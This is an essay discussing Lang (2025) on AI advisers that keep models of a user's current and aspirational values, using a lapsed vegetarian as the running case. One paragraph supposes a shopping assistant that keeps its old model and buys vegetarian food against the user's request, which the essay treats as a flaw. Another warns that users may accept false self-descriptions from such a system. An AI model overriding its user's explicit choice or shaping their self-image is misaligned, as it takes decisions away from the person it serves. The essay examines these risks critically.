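Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, considers AI advisers that use extended conversation to help people live by their own values. Such an adviser would maintain one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to become. Lang asks when it should keep these models and when it should update them because the user seems to have changed.

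Suppose a lapsed vegetarian has told the adviser they want to give up meat again. On a trip, their host offers them a meat dish, and when the adviser mentions their goal, they deny having it. The adviser may have misunderstood them, their values may have changed, or they may be giving in to temptation and disowning a value they still hold. Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user explain themselves to each other and discuss any gap between what the user says and does. The adviser would never veto the user's choice, but it might ask what they were thinking and feeling, and whether a goal had seemed too demanding before. It would expect a fuller explanation for a sudden, major change than for a small one. If the answer stayed unclear, it would leave its models unchanged and wait for more evidence.

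Lang suggests that "I never believed that" is a sign of a misunderstanding and "I no longer believe that" is a sign of a change of values. This assumes that users are truthful and understand themselves. A user who wanted the assistant's approval could learn to say "no longer" and describe a moving experience. Lang also says that a feeling of having betrayed oneself may be evidence of temptation, but a user can easily hide that feeling.

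Lang's adviser also only gives advice, so users can ignore it while it decides whether to update its model of them. If an assistant that does the shopping keeps its old model, it buys vegetarian food and in effect overrides the user's request. It could avoid this by treating a single request separately from the long-term record, so that users wouldn't need to pretend their views had changed to get one meal. It would order the meat dish tonight and still plan vegetarian meals for next week, until the user had explained the change.

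The conversation can itself change what the user wants. Lang warns that people may accept false claims about themselves from a machine that seems to know them better than they do, and that such claims can become true. The post *Humans are not agents* describes someone who never wants to live past a hundred but each year wants to live one more year. An assistant arranges their diary and can choose which of two philosophers they meet first. One would persuade them to follow their long-term wish and the other their short-term wish, and after the first meeting they will never change their mind. The assistant can't avoid choosing for them, because they have to meet one of the two first.

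Lang's default for users without strong views is an adviser that mainly states facts neutrally, so that it influences them as little as possible. The assistant might tell Alice, "In March you asked me to refuse this," without saying which wish it thinks is wiser, but it would still be choosing which of her old messages to show her.
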